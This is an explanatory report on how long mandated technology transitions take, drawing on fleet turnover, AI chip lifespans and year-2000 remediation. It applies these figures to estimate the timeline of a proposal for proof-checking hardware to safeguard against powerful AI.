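# How long mandated technology transitions have taken in practice

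## What is a mandated technology transition, and how is its length measured?

In a mandated technology transition, a government, or an industry body that controls the market, requires one technology to replace another by a stated date. Broadcasters moved from analogue to digital television under such orders, and card companies pressed shops in the United States to replace magnetic-stripe readers with chip readers. Other cases are repairing computer programs before the year 2000, shutting down old mobile networks, moving to a new system of internet addresses (IPv6), fitting filters to old diesel engines, and installing smart electricity meters.

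How long past mandated transitions took matters to anyone proposing a new one. A recent proposal from AI safety research, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), would require powerful machines to check a mathematical proof that an action is safe before taking it. The length of a single transition has several correct answers, depending on which machines the mandate covers and which events mark the start and end.

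### New equipment and equipment in use

The installed base is all the units of the old technology in use on the day a mandate begins. A new-equipment mandate applies only to units sold after a certain date. An in-use mandate also applies to equipment that people already own, which they must replace or retrofit by adding a compliant part. A holdout is an owner or user who has not complied by the deadline, whatever the reason. Some holdouts refuse, while others have never heard of the rule or are still waiting for an installer.

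The two kinds of coverage can differ widely, as they did for the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) reports that every new car sold in the United States had a converter within a year of the technology's regulated introduction. Converters took 10 years to reach 80 percent of the cars on the road, and 20 years to reach 98 percent. The transition is therefore one of the fastest on record if measured by new-car sales, but slow if measured by cars in use.

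Lawmakers still mostly choose new-equipment mandates. Economists call them vintage-differentiated regulation, and Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found them throughout American environmental law as well as in building codes and workplace safety rules. It usually costs less to build a part into a new plant than to add it to an old one, and changing the rules for people who have already bought equipment seems unfair. Politics also favours these mandates, because current owners can organise against a rule, while future buyers do not yet know it will affect them. Existing firms may even welcome strict standards for new plants because they keep competitors out.

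These rules rely on firms replacing old machines, but they also delay that replacement. In Stavins's model, a firm keeps a machine until the rising cost of maintaining it equals the net revenue it brings in. When a rule makes new machines more expensive, net revenue per machine has to rise before anyone buys a new one, and at that higher revenue an old machine is worth maintaining for longer. The empirical studies that Stavins surveys confirm the delay, and some also find that it held back the environmental gain the rule was meant to achieve.

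### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose a country wants its bakeries to replace their gas ovens with ovens that shut off the gas when the flame goes out. Engineers finish the technical standard in year 0. In year 3, parliament adopts a mandate that requires 90 percent of ovens to comply by year 8. But only half comply by year 9, 90 percent by year 12, and 99 percent by year 15.

The measured length of the transition depends on where the count starts and ends. It took 4 years from the deadline to reach the 90 percent that parliament asked for, or 9 years if the count starts with the vote in parliament. Counting from the standard until the last few bakeries switched gives 15 years.

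| Clock starts at | Years to 50 percent | Years to 90 percent | Years to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished standard (year 0) | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Adoption of the mandate (year 3) | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| First deadline (year 8) | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Researchers disagree about how to measure a transition's length. Benjamin Sovacool argued in 2016 that some energy transitions had gone quickly. Grubler and colleagues replied that he had measured only up to a market share of 25 percent, whereas the historical studies he used for comparison measured up to 50 percent, and that this difference alone halved his durations. They also objected to his use of sales figures for Brazil's flexible-fuel cars, which made up about 90 percent of new purchases in 2009 but only 40 percent of registered cars a year later.

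The choice of start date can leave out even more time than the choice of end date. New technologies usually go through a long trial period before many people buy them. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies by Bento and Wilson, who found that this period lasted 22 years on average, ending when 2.5 percent of potential users had adopted the technology. Measuring from the mandate leaves those years out. This matters little when the product is already on sale, but it makes the transition look shorter than it was when the mandate is for something that nobody yet makes.

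Two measures allow a fair comparison between cases. Completion time is the number of years from the adoption of a mandate until compliance reaches a stated level, normally 90 percent. Slippage is the time between the first official deadline and the date its goal was met. The bakery ovens took 9 years to reach 90 percent compliance, with a slippage of 4 years. If a transition has not yet reached its goal, both figures are minimums that increase each year.

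Ninety percent adoption is a compromise, since 50 percent is too low for a rule meant to cover everyone and 99 percent may never be reached. For example, electric motors supplied about 4 percent of mechanical power in American factories in 1898 and levelled off at around 90 percent some four decades later, presumably because other motors suited certain specialised jobs better (Hall, 2004, *Innovation and Diffusion*).

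### Why the last part is slow

If one plots the share of users who have adopted a technology against time, the result is usually an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a long flat end. The commonest mathematical form is the logistic curve,

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where f is the share at time t, m is the moment at which half have adopted, and k sets the steepness. The share grows at a rate of k × f × (1 − f), so growth needs both people who have adopted and people who have not. It peaks at the halfway mark. By the time the share reaches 99 percent, the rate has fallen to about one twenty-fifth of that peak.

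Researchers usually give the duration as the time from 10 to 90 percent. Going from 1 to 99 percent takes about twice as long. Grübler, in *Time for a Change*, found that the American canal network took 31 years by the shorter measure and about sixty by the longer one. On a logistic curve, going from 90 to 99 percent takes more than half as long as going from 10 to 90. The bakery ovens roughly follow such a curve, taking six years to go from 10 to 90 percent and three more to reach 99.

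Hall describes two mechanisms that produce the shape. In one, people differ in how much they gain from the new technology, and each adopts once the gain exceeds the cost. Most people's gains are near the average, so most adopt in the middle years, and those who gain least adopt last. In the other, people would gain equally but learn of the technology from one another, so the spread slows when few uninformed people remain. Both mechanisms probably operate in most cases, but they call for different remedies for the last adopters, since a leaflet will help owners who have not heard of the rule but not those who lose money by complying.

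Hall adds that owners choose between adopting now and adopting later, and that much of the cost cannot be recovered once they adopt. Waiting therefore has value when the benefits are uncertain. By the same logic, owners under a mandate have a reason to wait if they suspect that the deadline will move.

Most of the curves in this literature describe free choices, such as buying a radio or a washing machine, but the catalytic converter provides some evidence that they also apply to compulsory change. Grübler reports that it took 12 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of the American car fleet, the same time that cars took to replace horses. He suggests that the times match because horses and cars both had working lives of about ten to twelve years.

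Governments and industry bodies have four main tools for giving owners a reason to replace old technology. A liability shift moves the cost of a loss, such as a fraudulent card payment, onto the party that has not adopted the new technology. A subsidy pays part of the cost of changing. A hard cutoff is a date after which the old technology stops working for everyone, as when the last analogue transmitter is switched off. A procurement rule requires a government to buy only compliant products, or its contractors to use them.

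### The proposal for proof-checking hardware

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. They expect such a system, or someone misusing it, to find any flaw people leave in their defences. They therefore turn to mathematics, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

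Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme centers on the provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before allowing a physical action. A formal specification is a rule written in a logical language exact enough for a machine to check. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA, and sends drones to spread it. Under their scheme, the DNA synthesizer would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. The graphics processors that run AI programs would execute only certified code, and chip factories would not sell processors that lacked the check.

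The check itself comes from computer science of the 1990s. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, asked how the core of an operating system could safely run a program from a stranger. Their answer was proof-carrying code, a program that arrives together with a proof of its own good behaviour. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure:

1. The receiving side publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
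2. The producer compiles the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving computer runs a short, simple checker over the proof.
4. If the proof passes, the computer runs the program as often as needed, with no further checks.

The receiver has to trust only the checker and the policy, not the producer. If someone alters the program on the way, the check will normally fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe. The producer has to find the proof, which is the hard part. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack, whereas anyone can confirm that a needle is a needle; a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

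Necula's worked example proved only that a small routine for adding up numbers in a list handled memory correctly. A proof that a DNA synthesizer will do no harm needs a formal description of biology and of harm, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for extreme scepticism about such strong guarantees in the near term. Progress since then has come mainly in software. Tegmark (2025), in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by requiring a separately checkable proof for each call that an agent requests. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the surrounding system. None of this work involves building a checker into a drone.

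The proposal is a mandated transition because, by law, "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would be mandated" to block code without a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic. In the later *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that advanced AI will make rules based on liability obsolete, partly because such AI can hide its origins. If he is right, shifting liability would be a weak way to get this hardware adopted.

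The 2023 paper gives top priority to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the processors that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. It sets no deadline, target share or period for replacing machines already in use. In response to the objection that fully automating programming and verification will take decades, the paper notes that most researchers had expected what GPT-4 already did to be decades away. This response covers software but leaves open how long owners would take to replace their equipment. The follow-up essay *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* says that replacing today's insecure hardware will be "a much larger project" than replacing its code.

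The paper also doesn't settle whether the rule would apply only to new machines. Its wording about "providers" suggests that it would, but its promise that nobody could run a dangerous program on unchecked hardware requires that hardly any unchecked hardware remain. Even 90 percent compliance would not be enough, since a malicious user needs only one unchecked machine. The slow last stage of adoption therefore matters more here than it did for catalytic converters, where each additional car fitted with one made the air a little cleaner.

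### Limits of the sample

The transitions that people study are a biased sample of the mandates governments have issued. Famous cases get more attention than obscure ones, and they are often famous for a dramatic date or a conspicuous failure. Grübler remarks that a realistic history of innovations in general would consist mostly of "nonstarters". American inventors, for instance, took out more than a thousand patents on devices to catch sparks from steam locomotives, and none of them solved the problem.

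Abandoned mandates are especially poorly documented. In the 1960s, California car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars with emission controls. Stavins mentions this in a footnote, quoting a 1986 book. An abandoned mandate has no completion time, so it is left out of any average. The remaining cases therefore probably make mandates look faster and more certain to finish than they are. Nobody can say how large the error is without a count of the failures.

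The dates also come from different sources. Legislatures and regulators set some of them. Card companies chose the date on which fraud liability shifted in American shops, mobile operators often choose when to close a network, and the year 2000 deadline came from the calendar. A legislature generally has to postpone a deadline in public, whereas a company can change its plan with or without announcing it. A two-year delay to a statutory deadline is therefore not quite comparable to a two-year delay in a company's plan.

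## How far does the working life of equipment limit the pace?

If a mandate covers only new units, old ones stay in use until their owners retire them. How long the transition takes depends on how long machines last and how fast their total number is growing. A short formula combines the two to give the shortest time in which such a mandate could succeed if every seller obeyed it from the first day.

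### The replacement formula

Suppose that from a certain day every new unit complies, and that no older unit does. Let S(t) be the share of the old units still in use after t years. If the stock began with N units, N × S(t) old ones remain. Over the same period, a total that grows at a rate of g a year reaches N × (1 + g)^t. Dividing the first number by the second gives the old share of the stock:

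$$\text{old share}(t) = \frac{S(t)}{(1+g)^t}$$

The stock reaches 90 percent compliance when old units make up 10 percent of it. Owners can lower that share by retiring old units or by adding new ones.

Suppose now that the rule in the bakery example covers only new ovens, the number of ovens doesn't grow, and each oven lasts exactly 15 years. If bakers have always bought ovens at a steady pace, the ovens in use on the rule's first day have ages spread evenly from 0 to 15 years, and one-fifteenth of them wear out each year. S(t) is then 1 − t/15, which falls to 10 percent after 13.5 years.

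If ovens instead have the same risk of failing every year, whatever their age, and their mean life is still 15 years, S(t) becomes e^(−t/15). It then takes 15 × ln 10, or about 34.5 years, to fall to 10 percent. Reaching 99 percent compliance takes 69 years, compared with just under 15 years when every oven has the same life.

The mean life of a new oven is the same in both cases, but the ovens already in use have different amounts of life left. With a fixed life they have 7.5 years left on average. With a constant risk, an old oven is as likely to survive the next year as a new one, so the average is the full 15. For a stock of steady size, the general rule is

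$$\text{average remaining life} = \frac{\mu}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

where μ is the mean life and σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A fixed life has a σ of zero, while under a constant risk σ equals μ, which doubles the average. The effect on the last few units is larger still, because a handful of machines will survive for several times the mean. A regulator who knows only that ovens last "about 15 years" therefore can't tell whether the rule needs 13 years or 35.

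Growth shortens these times, but not by much for mature products. S&P Global counted 289 million cars and light trucks in the United States, up 3 million, or about 1 percent, in a year. At that rate, the 34.5 years fall to about 30 and the 13.5 years hardly change. S&P Global Mobility's *What's really driving the aftermarket in 2026?* (2026) forecasts faster growth for the world's fleet, from 1.6 billion vehicles in 2025 to 1.9 billion in 2034. That is nearly 2 percent a year, which would reduce the 34.5 years to about 27.

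### Fleet turnover in cars

Cars are the best test of the formula because governments register them and so know how old they are. A car's risk of being scrapped rises with age, so cars should fall between the two oven examples. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) puts the American scrappage rate at 4.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a mean life of about 22 years. With 1 percent growth, the formula then predicts that 8 percent of cars will be more than 20 years old if all cars have the same life, and 33 percent if the risk is constant. Vasilash's *Vehicles Keep Rolling Along* reports early 2026 figures from the data company Experian that put the actual share at 18.5 percent, close to halfway between the two predictions.

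By this figure, if lawmakers had required a feature in all new cars 20 model years ago, and no earlier car had it, nearly one American car in five would still lack it today.

Carmakers usually fit a feature to some models long before a rule requires it, so the transition is already under way when the rule takes effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates how far several such features have spread. The institute, an American non-profit that analyses insurance data, used 30 years of registrations to calculate what share of cars disappears at each age. It applied those rates to the years up to 2050, lowering them slightly for each new model year because cars have been lasting longer.

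| Feature | First model year | In all new cars from | Share of fleet in 2023 | Forecast year for 95 percent of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control (helps prevent skids) | 1995 | September 2011, by law | 80 percent | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | May 2018, by law | 57 percent | 2040 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | September 2022, by industry pledge | 28 percent | 2045 |

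The third column's dates for "all new cars" are approximate, because the heaviest pickup trucks had longer to comply and the braking pledge covered nearly all vehicles. The figure for stability control also includes cars that offered it as an optional extra, which the buyer may have declined.

Each feature takes 22 or 23 years to go from nearly all new cars to 95 percent of cars on the road, and 38 or 39 years to get there from its first model year. Counting from the adoption of the rule, as completion time does, would give a figure in between. By the 2004 model year, seven years before the law took full effect, stability control was already standard on 23 percent of model lines and optional on another 14 percent.

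Automatic braking shows the gap between sales and use most clearly. Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light Duty Vehicles* reports that by August 2023 all 20 participating carmakers had kept their promise to install it. The institute estimated that nearly three-quarters of the cars on the road that year still had no such system. A stricter rule for carmakers could not have closed that gap, because they were already installing automatic braking in almost everything they sold.

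These dates are forecasts, but they have been fairly stable. F&I and Showroom's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2018) gave the institute's date for automatic braking as 2045, the same year the institute predicted in 2024. The last few percent are much less certain. The institute assumes in its model that every feature will eventually reach 100 percent, but none has done so yet. The institute concedes that this may never happen, because some people keep old cars as collectors' items.

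Fleet turnover has also slowed over time, so a legislator who used the catalytic converter as a guide today would promise results too early. Stability control took 12 years after its rule took full effect to reach 80 percent of American cars, despite its head start, while the catalytic converter took 10. Cars now last longer. According to SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*, the average American passenger car was 8.9 years old in 2000 and 14.5 years old in 2025. Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) reports that scrappage rates between 2015 and 2025 were about one-fifth lower than in the previous 15 years, which kept some 22 million extra vehicles on the road.

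The same rule would also take longer in some countries than in others. The average car is under 7 years old in China and nearly 13 in the United States, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026). In Poland, the average passenger car was 16.24 years old at the end of 2025, according to Interia's *Auta w Polsce są coraz starsze. Padł kolejny rekord*. A young fleet can mean either that owners scrap their cars early or that they bought most of them recently. The share of old cars falls quickly in both cases, but only early scrapping reduces their number.

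### Machines that nobody registers

Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and production lines, are harder to study because there is generally no public register that lists them by age. The same is true of laboratory machines such as DNA synthesizers, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to cover. If controllers last 15 years on average, which is a guess, the floor is between 13.5 and 34.5 years for a stock that isn't growing. Narrowing that range would require a survey of the ages of machines in use, because a manufacturer's estimate of average life doesn't show how much lifetimes vary.

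### How long AI chips stay in use

AI chips have shorter working lives than cars, and their numbers, unlike those of cars, have been growing very quickly. Suppose a chip lasts 5 years on average, with a constant risk of retirement, and the total number of chips in use doubles every year. After t years, the chips in use at the start make up a share of the total equal to e^(−t/5) divided by 2^t. This share falls below 10 percent after about 2.6 years, when 60 percent of the old chips are still running. After three years, the old chips make up only 7 percent of the total, but 55 percent of them are still in use.

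Most of the speed comes from the assumption that the number of chips doubles, which was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If the number grew at the 1 percent rate measured for American cars, reaching 90 percent compliance would take about 11 years.

Investors have also argued since late 2025 about whether the 5-year life is right. Their concern is depreciation, which spreads a machine's cost over its expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Longer estimates therefore raise reported profits. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that when Meta extended the expected life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, its depreciation for that year fell by $2.92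 billion.

Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 American housing collapse, argues that such estimates are far too long. He calculated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, whose analysts said that better software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip two to three times faster than its initial version. They also said that older chips remain good enough to answer users' queries, and that Google was still fully using some of its own AI chips after seven or eight years.

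The evidence for very short GPU lifespans is thin. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* relies on an anonymous Google engineer, who estimated that chips under heavy use last one to three years. Data from systems in use suggest that physical failure is much rarer than this estimate implies. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites Delta, a university computing cluster whose operators replaced 0.36 percent of their A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s. The H100 figure covers only 146 days, which is too short to show how the chips age.

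Zeoli also explains that a higher figure many people quote, a failure rate of 9 percent a year, counts interrupted jobs rather than chips that had to be replaced. It comes from Meta, which recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about 9 per hundred chips a year. A restart fixes most memory errors without anyone replacing the chip.

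Cloud companies seem to retire chips for commercial reasons, long before most of the chips break. Google Cloud closed its last service on Nvidia's P100 in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after launch, and both companies dropped the K80 after about seven. A typical chip worked for slightly less time than this, since the companies probably bought many of them a year or more after launch. But a chip that leaves a large cloud company may go on working for someone else.

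Scarcity has lengthened working lives further. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the rental price of an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. In October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using chips after writing off their full cost. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, put the useful life at eight years or more, according to *Nvidia* (2026), another Russian report. Huang has an interest in telling buyers that his chips will last, but the rental prices also suggest that chips are staying useful for longer, though prices could fall if supply catches up.

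Rajgopal argues that the continued use of old chips does not show that the accounting is right, because a chip may run for years while earning little. For a mandate, however, whether the chip still runs is what matters, because a chip that adds almost nothing to profits can still execute a dangerous program. The relevant lifespan is therefore closer to the cloud companies' seven to nine years than to the roughly three years that the pessimists use in their accounts.

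The choice makes little difference to the old share of a stock that doubles every year, but a large one to the number of old chips:

| Mean life of a chip | Years until old chips are 10 percent of the stock | Old chips still running at that point | Years until nine-tenths of old chips are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2 | 47 percent | 6.9 |
| 5 years | 2.6 | 60 percent | 11.5 |
| 8 years | 2.8 | 70 percent | 18.4 |

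If the goal is for most computing to run on compliant chips, the second column applies, and rapid growth makes the transition fairly quick. But Tegmark and Omohundro want malicious users to have no unchecked machine to run on, so the times in the last column, which growth does not shorten, matter more for their proposal.

### When service life is not a lower bound

The formula assumes that old units stay non-compliant until their owners retire them at the usual age. Where that assumption fails, a transition can beat the floor. Owners may be able to retrofit, as many did with diesel filters, or add an adapter, as television viewers did with converter boxes. If owners bring a share r of the remaining old units into compliance each year, the formula becomes

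$$\text{old share}(t) = \frac{S(t)\,(1-r)^t}{(1+g)^t}$$

If ovens last 15 years on average and face the same risk of replacement each year, whatever their age, replacement alone takes 34.5 years to reach 90 percent compliance. Also converting one-fifth of the remaining non-compliant ovens each year cuts this to about 8 years. Even a modest retrofit programme can achieve compliance sooner than waiting for replacements, provided a compliant part exists and owners agree to fit it.

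Software updates can be faster still, since nobody has to make or install a part. Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an electronic immobilizer, a device that stops a thief from starting the engine. They later offered owners a software upgrade, and CollisionWeek reported in August 2024 that the Highway Loss Data Institute had found lower theft rates as a result. The upgrade worked on existing cars, but owners had to accept it. A software update may not be enough for a provable contract, which depends on secure hardware. If an old machine has no secure component, the program that checks proofs would run on hardware that an attacker could tamper with.

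Owners also scrap working machines when keeping them no longer pays, as the cloud companies did with their older chips. A supplier can hasten this by withdrawing support. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software programmers use to run its chips, that dropped support for the V100's generation. Earlier versions still worked, so the chips became less useful but were not disabled. A government could go further and pay owners to scrap their machines, or forbid their use.

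The formula can also predict too fast a transition. It bases S(t) on past data, but a costly mandate gives owners a reason to keep old machines longer, as Stavins found for environmental rules. It also ignores second-hand imports. Poland imported 855,587 used cars in 2025, with an average age of 12.5 years, and registered about 597,000 new ones. Cars counted as retired in one country were back in use in another, where a rule for new cars would not apply to them.

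## What did the fixed deadline of the year 2000 achieve?

Preparing computers for the year 2000 mostly meant changing software, so owners did not have to wait for their machines to wear out. They had to finish by 1 January 2000, a date nobody could postpone.

### The fault and two ways to repair it

For decades programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. Suppose a pension office's program calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1940, it correctly gives 99 − 40 = 59 in 1999, but in 2000 it gives 00 − 40 = −40. Depending on the rest of the code, the program might then stop, refuse her a pension, or drop the minus sign and treat her as a 40-year-old.

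The thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, this was simple in concept but huge and tedious in practice, because date fields could be hidden almost anywhere in a program. Programmers also had to convert the stored records and update every other program that read them.

Windowing left the stored data unchanged. The programmer chose a pivot year, such as 30, and set the program to read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The woman's age came out correctly as 2000 − 1940 = 60. But a window covers only a hundred years. The same program would read a 1925 birth year as 2025, and on 1 January 2030 it will read the current year as 1930.

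Windowing therefore met the deadline by postponing the fault. It assumed that someone would replace the program before the pivot year, as the original programmers had assumed about 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned of trouble as pivot years approached, and of errors when systems with different pivots exchanged two-digit years. It also reported that most repairs outside the United States were made by turning computers' clocks back, which someone would eventually have to undo.

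### The repair sequence

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published a guide for agencies. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) describes work that falls into five steps:

1. **Inventory.** The agency lists its systems, their owners and the data they exchange. Many organisations discovered that they had no accurate list.
2. **Assessment.** Staff rank the systems by the harm a failure would do and decide which to repair, replace or retire. They cannot repair a program if nobody has kept its source code, the version that people can read.
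3. **Repair.** Programmers change the code and build "bridges" that convert dates passing between repaired and unrepaired systems.
4. **Testing.** Staff test each program alone, then together with the systems it depends on, using dates before and after the change.
5. **Contingency planning.** The agency prepares manual procedures in case a system fails anyway.

GAO expected testing to take more than a year and over half of the budget, because systems depended on one another and repairs could introduce new errors. It estimated that formal tests would still find only 80 to 90 percent of errors.

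### How quickly federal agencies finished

The economist Quiggin (2005) writes in *The Y2K scare* that people interested in computers had been sharing the story of the Y2K problem since the 1980s. Politicians took notice only in the late 1990s, when it was too late to achieve full compliance cheaply. The first congressional hearing was in April 1996.

From 1997, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, published quarterly figures on "mission-critical" systems, those that agencies needed for their main work. The table combines these figures with a figure for March 1999 that GAO (1999) gave Congress.

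| Date | Share of mission-critical systems reported ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21 percent |
| August 1997 | 19 percent |
| November 1997 | 27 percent |
| February 1998 | 35 percent |
| May 1998 | 40 percent |
| February 1999 | 79 percent |
| March 1999 | 92 percent |
| June 1999 | 93 percent |
| December 1999 | 99.9 percent |

The dip in the summer of 1997 probably occurred because agencies were still adding systems to their inventories. Progress was still slow enough in 1998 to alarm the auditors. Nextgov's *GAO says agency systems headed for Y2K breakdown* (1998) reports a GAO official's estimate that agencies would have to work four times as fast. At the pace of the preceding six months, only about 81 percent of systems would have been ready by the end of 1999. Agencies replied that many repairs were nearly done and would soon be counted all at once, and the later figures support this.

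Some of the improvement came from a change in what agencies counted. In November 1997 the White House figures covered 8,589 mission-critical systems. A year later they covered 6,696, after a drop of 647 in a single quarter, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998). OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) listed 6,167 of 6,175 as ready. Agencies had retired some systems and reclassified others as less important, and they reported more than 97 percent of their less important systems ready too. Comparing the 6,167 with the 1997 total, which gives 72 percent, therefore understates their progress.

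The figures also relied on agencies' own reports, some of which GAO found inaccurate. A windowed program could count as ready even though windowing only postponed the date fault, so an unknown number of the finished systems still contained it.

The government took about three years to pass 90 percent, counting from fiscal year 1996, when OMB began supervising the work. OMB originally wanted every system in place by November 1999, then moved the deadline up to March of that year. Only 13 of the 24 main agencies met the new deadline, and eight systems were still unfinished in mid-December. The last systems were therefore at least nine months late, but OMB had set the deadline early enough for agencies to miss it and still finish before January 1, 2000.

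### What it cost

Federal agencies' estimates of their own costs rose from $3.9 billion in late 1997 to $6.4 billion a year later and $8.38 billion in December 1999. The last figure covers fiscal years 1996 to 2000. It excludes both the federal share of repairs to state systems and replacements that agencies would have bought anyway.

Estimates for whole countries are much rougher. The Senate Special Committee collected several, including two from the research firms Gartner Group and International Data Corporation. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, estimated private spending worldwide at $200 billion.

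| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150 to 225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
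| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

The highest estimate of US spending on the year 2000 problem is more than twice the lowest, and there was no agreed method for calculating it. Many organisations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code. It was also unclear how to count a new computer that a company bought in 1998 instead of 2001. The Commerce Department noted that some of the spending was on investments that companies would otherwise have made later.

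### How government pushed the work along

The government relied mainly on supervision and money. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) counts more than 160 GAO reports and testimonies on the subject. A House subcommittee gave agencies letter grades, and it gave the government as a whole a D in late 1998. A procurement rule generally required agencies to buy only products that were compliant or could be made so. Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and agencies could rehire retired programmers without financial penalty.

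The federal government had less control over private companies. The Senate Special Committee concluded that there was too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators. Most firms therefore faced a fixed deadline but no government mandate to meet it.

The government mainly tried to get companies to share what they knew. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded listed companies that their duty to inform investors covered year 2000 problems. Disclosure was still poor in March 1998, and some companies left the subject out because they considered it no material threat. Companies also feared that statements about their products could be used against them in court. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 therefore limited their liability for good-faith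 statements. The Y2K Act of July 1999 set procedures and limits for lawsuits over year 2000 failures, partly so that companies would spend their time on repairs instead of litigation.

Both laws reduced legal risk, whereas a liability shift uses legal risk to make people act. Quiggin thinks there was already too much legal risk. A manager who skipped repairs and then had a system fail would almost certainly lose in court, while nobody would sue a manager for repairing too much. He argues that this imbalance helps explain why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are common, did the most repair work.

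### Was the work necessary?

Very little went wrong in January 2000, and people still disagree about why. Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, argues that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. It still had no serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools that had done little or nothing. He also notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. He reasons that because nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was zero critical failures. His alternative was to "fix on failure", waiting for most systems to break before repairing them.

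The work's defenders, mostly people who ran or oversaw it, point to the failures that did happen. A Defense Department ground station could not process data from an intelligence satellite and did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear warning systems for aircraft stopped at eight sites for about two hours. By mid-February, contractors for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded. Surveys before the date change found that over 70 percent of companies had already had year 2000 faults, nearly all unnoticed by the public.

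The International Y2K Cooperation Center's explanation for Italy is that late starters benefited from others' work. The Center reports that repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and was expected to cost more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. Early testers had also found that dangerous equipment faults were confined to a small number of situations, so late starters could skip most of the checking.

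Quiggin replies that nobody could borrow the results if, as officials claimed, every device needed its own check. He adds that if borrowing did work, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. His first point is a strong objection to the official warnings about equipment, but it applies less well to software repairs, because a tool that finds dates in one company's code can find them in another's. Waiting would have been sensible for any single country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools to borrow.

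The Center says that countries more dependent on computers spent more, but this does not explain the differences in spending very well. The Center's index adjusts for the number of automated systems in a country, which should already have removed much of that effect, yet it still ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Later starts and poorly recorded costs may account for some of the remaining difference.

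The critics were largely right about chips built into machinery. Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2 to 3 percent, but by the end of 1999 testing had lowered the forecast to 0.001 percent. The experience of small firms also suggests that many could safely have waited, since they could fix a wrong date on an invoice within hours.

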